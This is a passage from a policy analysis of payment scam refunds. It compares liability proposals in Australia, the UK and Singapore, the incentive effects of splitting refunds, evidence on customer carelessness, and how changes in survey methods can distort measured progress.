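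Banks mostly want other companies to act earlier. In GASA's report, an executive at the American Bankers Association argues for stopping scams before the victim trusts the scammer, because it is often too late by the time of the payment. Martin reports in *Australia's scam crackdown just got mandatory* that Australian banks want to pay compensation only when they have broken the rules, and that they warn criminals could exploit automatic refunds. The House Republicans who backed slower payments also opposed making banks cover these losses. *Recommendations for a Task Force on Payment Scams* (Singleton, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, warns against "scapegoating" banks and payment services that are not at fault.

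Platforms and phone companies can argue that they don't handle the money. Amazon's statement in GASA's report describes its detection work and cooperation with others, but doesn't mention liability. Singapore's regulators hold banks responsible before phone companies because banks look after customers' money, while phone companies only carry the messages. That reasoning makes sense for a text impersonating a bank, but is less convincing for a fake investment advert, because a platform was paid to show it.

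Splitting refunds between companies can weaken each one's reason to prevent scams. Suppose a bank could prevent £200 of losses by spending £100. If it had to refund the full amount, the spending would be worthwhile. If it split every refund equally with a platform and a phone company, it would save only £67, less than it spent. Australia's plan partly avoids this because a company that ignores its duties also risks a penalty, though the effect depends on how demanding those duties are. The advocacy group Consumer Action (2026) wants specific rules that go beyond current practice, along with automatic refunds.

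Opponents of refunds usually argue that refunds make customers careless. SBS's *New plan to get up to $3,000 back in pockets of scam-hit* reports critics' concern that Australia's plan could encourage low-level scams. National Seniors Australia, by contrast, argues that a high enough threshold for automatic refunds would push companies to take prevention seriously.

British evidence gives the critics little support so far. Firms refused about 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care, and confirmed that the customer had invented the scam in only 0.5% of claims by value. But firms told Frontier Economics that carelessness is hard to prove, and a few suspected more invented claims than they could confirm. Only 24% of consumers knew about the rule in January 2025, so it could not have made most consumers careless. The risk could grow as more people learn about the rule.

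The fall in losses suggests that the British system does more than refund people, though critics quoted by Payment Expert (2026) call it an "expensive refund mechanism" that doesn't stop scams at their source. The rule puts no direct pressure on the platforms where many of the scams begin.

### When a new method looks like success

British refund rates show how much a change of definition can matter:

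| Refund rate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 54% | All confirmed losses before the rule (Frontier Economics) |
| 65% | All confirmed losses after the rule (Frontier Economics) |
| 61% | Personal losses in 2024 (UK Finance) |
| 88% | Losses in claims that firms judged refundable (Payment Systems Regulator) |
| 97% | Claims within the rule's scope (Payment Systems Regulator) |

The Payment Systems Regulator puts its 88% next to UK Finance's 61% but warns that the two are not directly comparable, so the 27-point gap is not a reliable measure of how much the rule raised refunds. Frontier Economics used the same method before and after the rule and found a rise of 11 percentage points.

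GASA's surveys could mislead a government even more. GASA's estimate for New Zealand fell by 83% between the 2025 and 2026 editions, but it also changed its survey questions between the two. A minister who had launched an anti-scam campaign in that time could have credited the campaign with the fall, even if the new questions had caused it.

Comparing New Zealand with another country would reveal the mistake. The share of New Zealanders who had lost money fell from 22.5% to 7.6%, but the American share also fell, from 22.3% to 9%, after the same change in survey method. If New Zealand's share had fallen in proportion to America's, it would have been about 9%. The 1.5-point gap is small enough to be chance, so the minister could claim almost no credit based on these surveys.

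Banks could get much better evidence by testing measures before applying them to everyone. For example, a bank could choose half of its customers at random and hold their large first payments to new accounts for a day. It would compare the two groups' losses over the next two years, including money sent by card, through other banks or to cryptocurrency exchanges. It would also count the honest payments it delayed. Because both groups would face the same scammers with the same AI tools, any difference in losses too large to be chance would be due to the delay.
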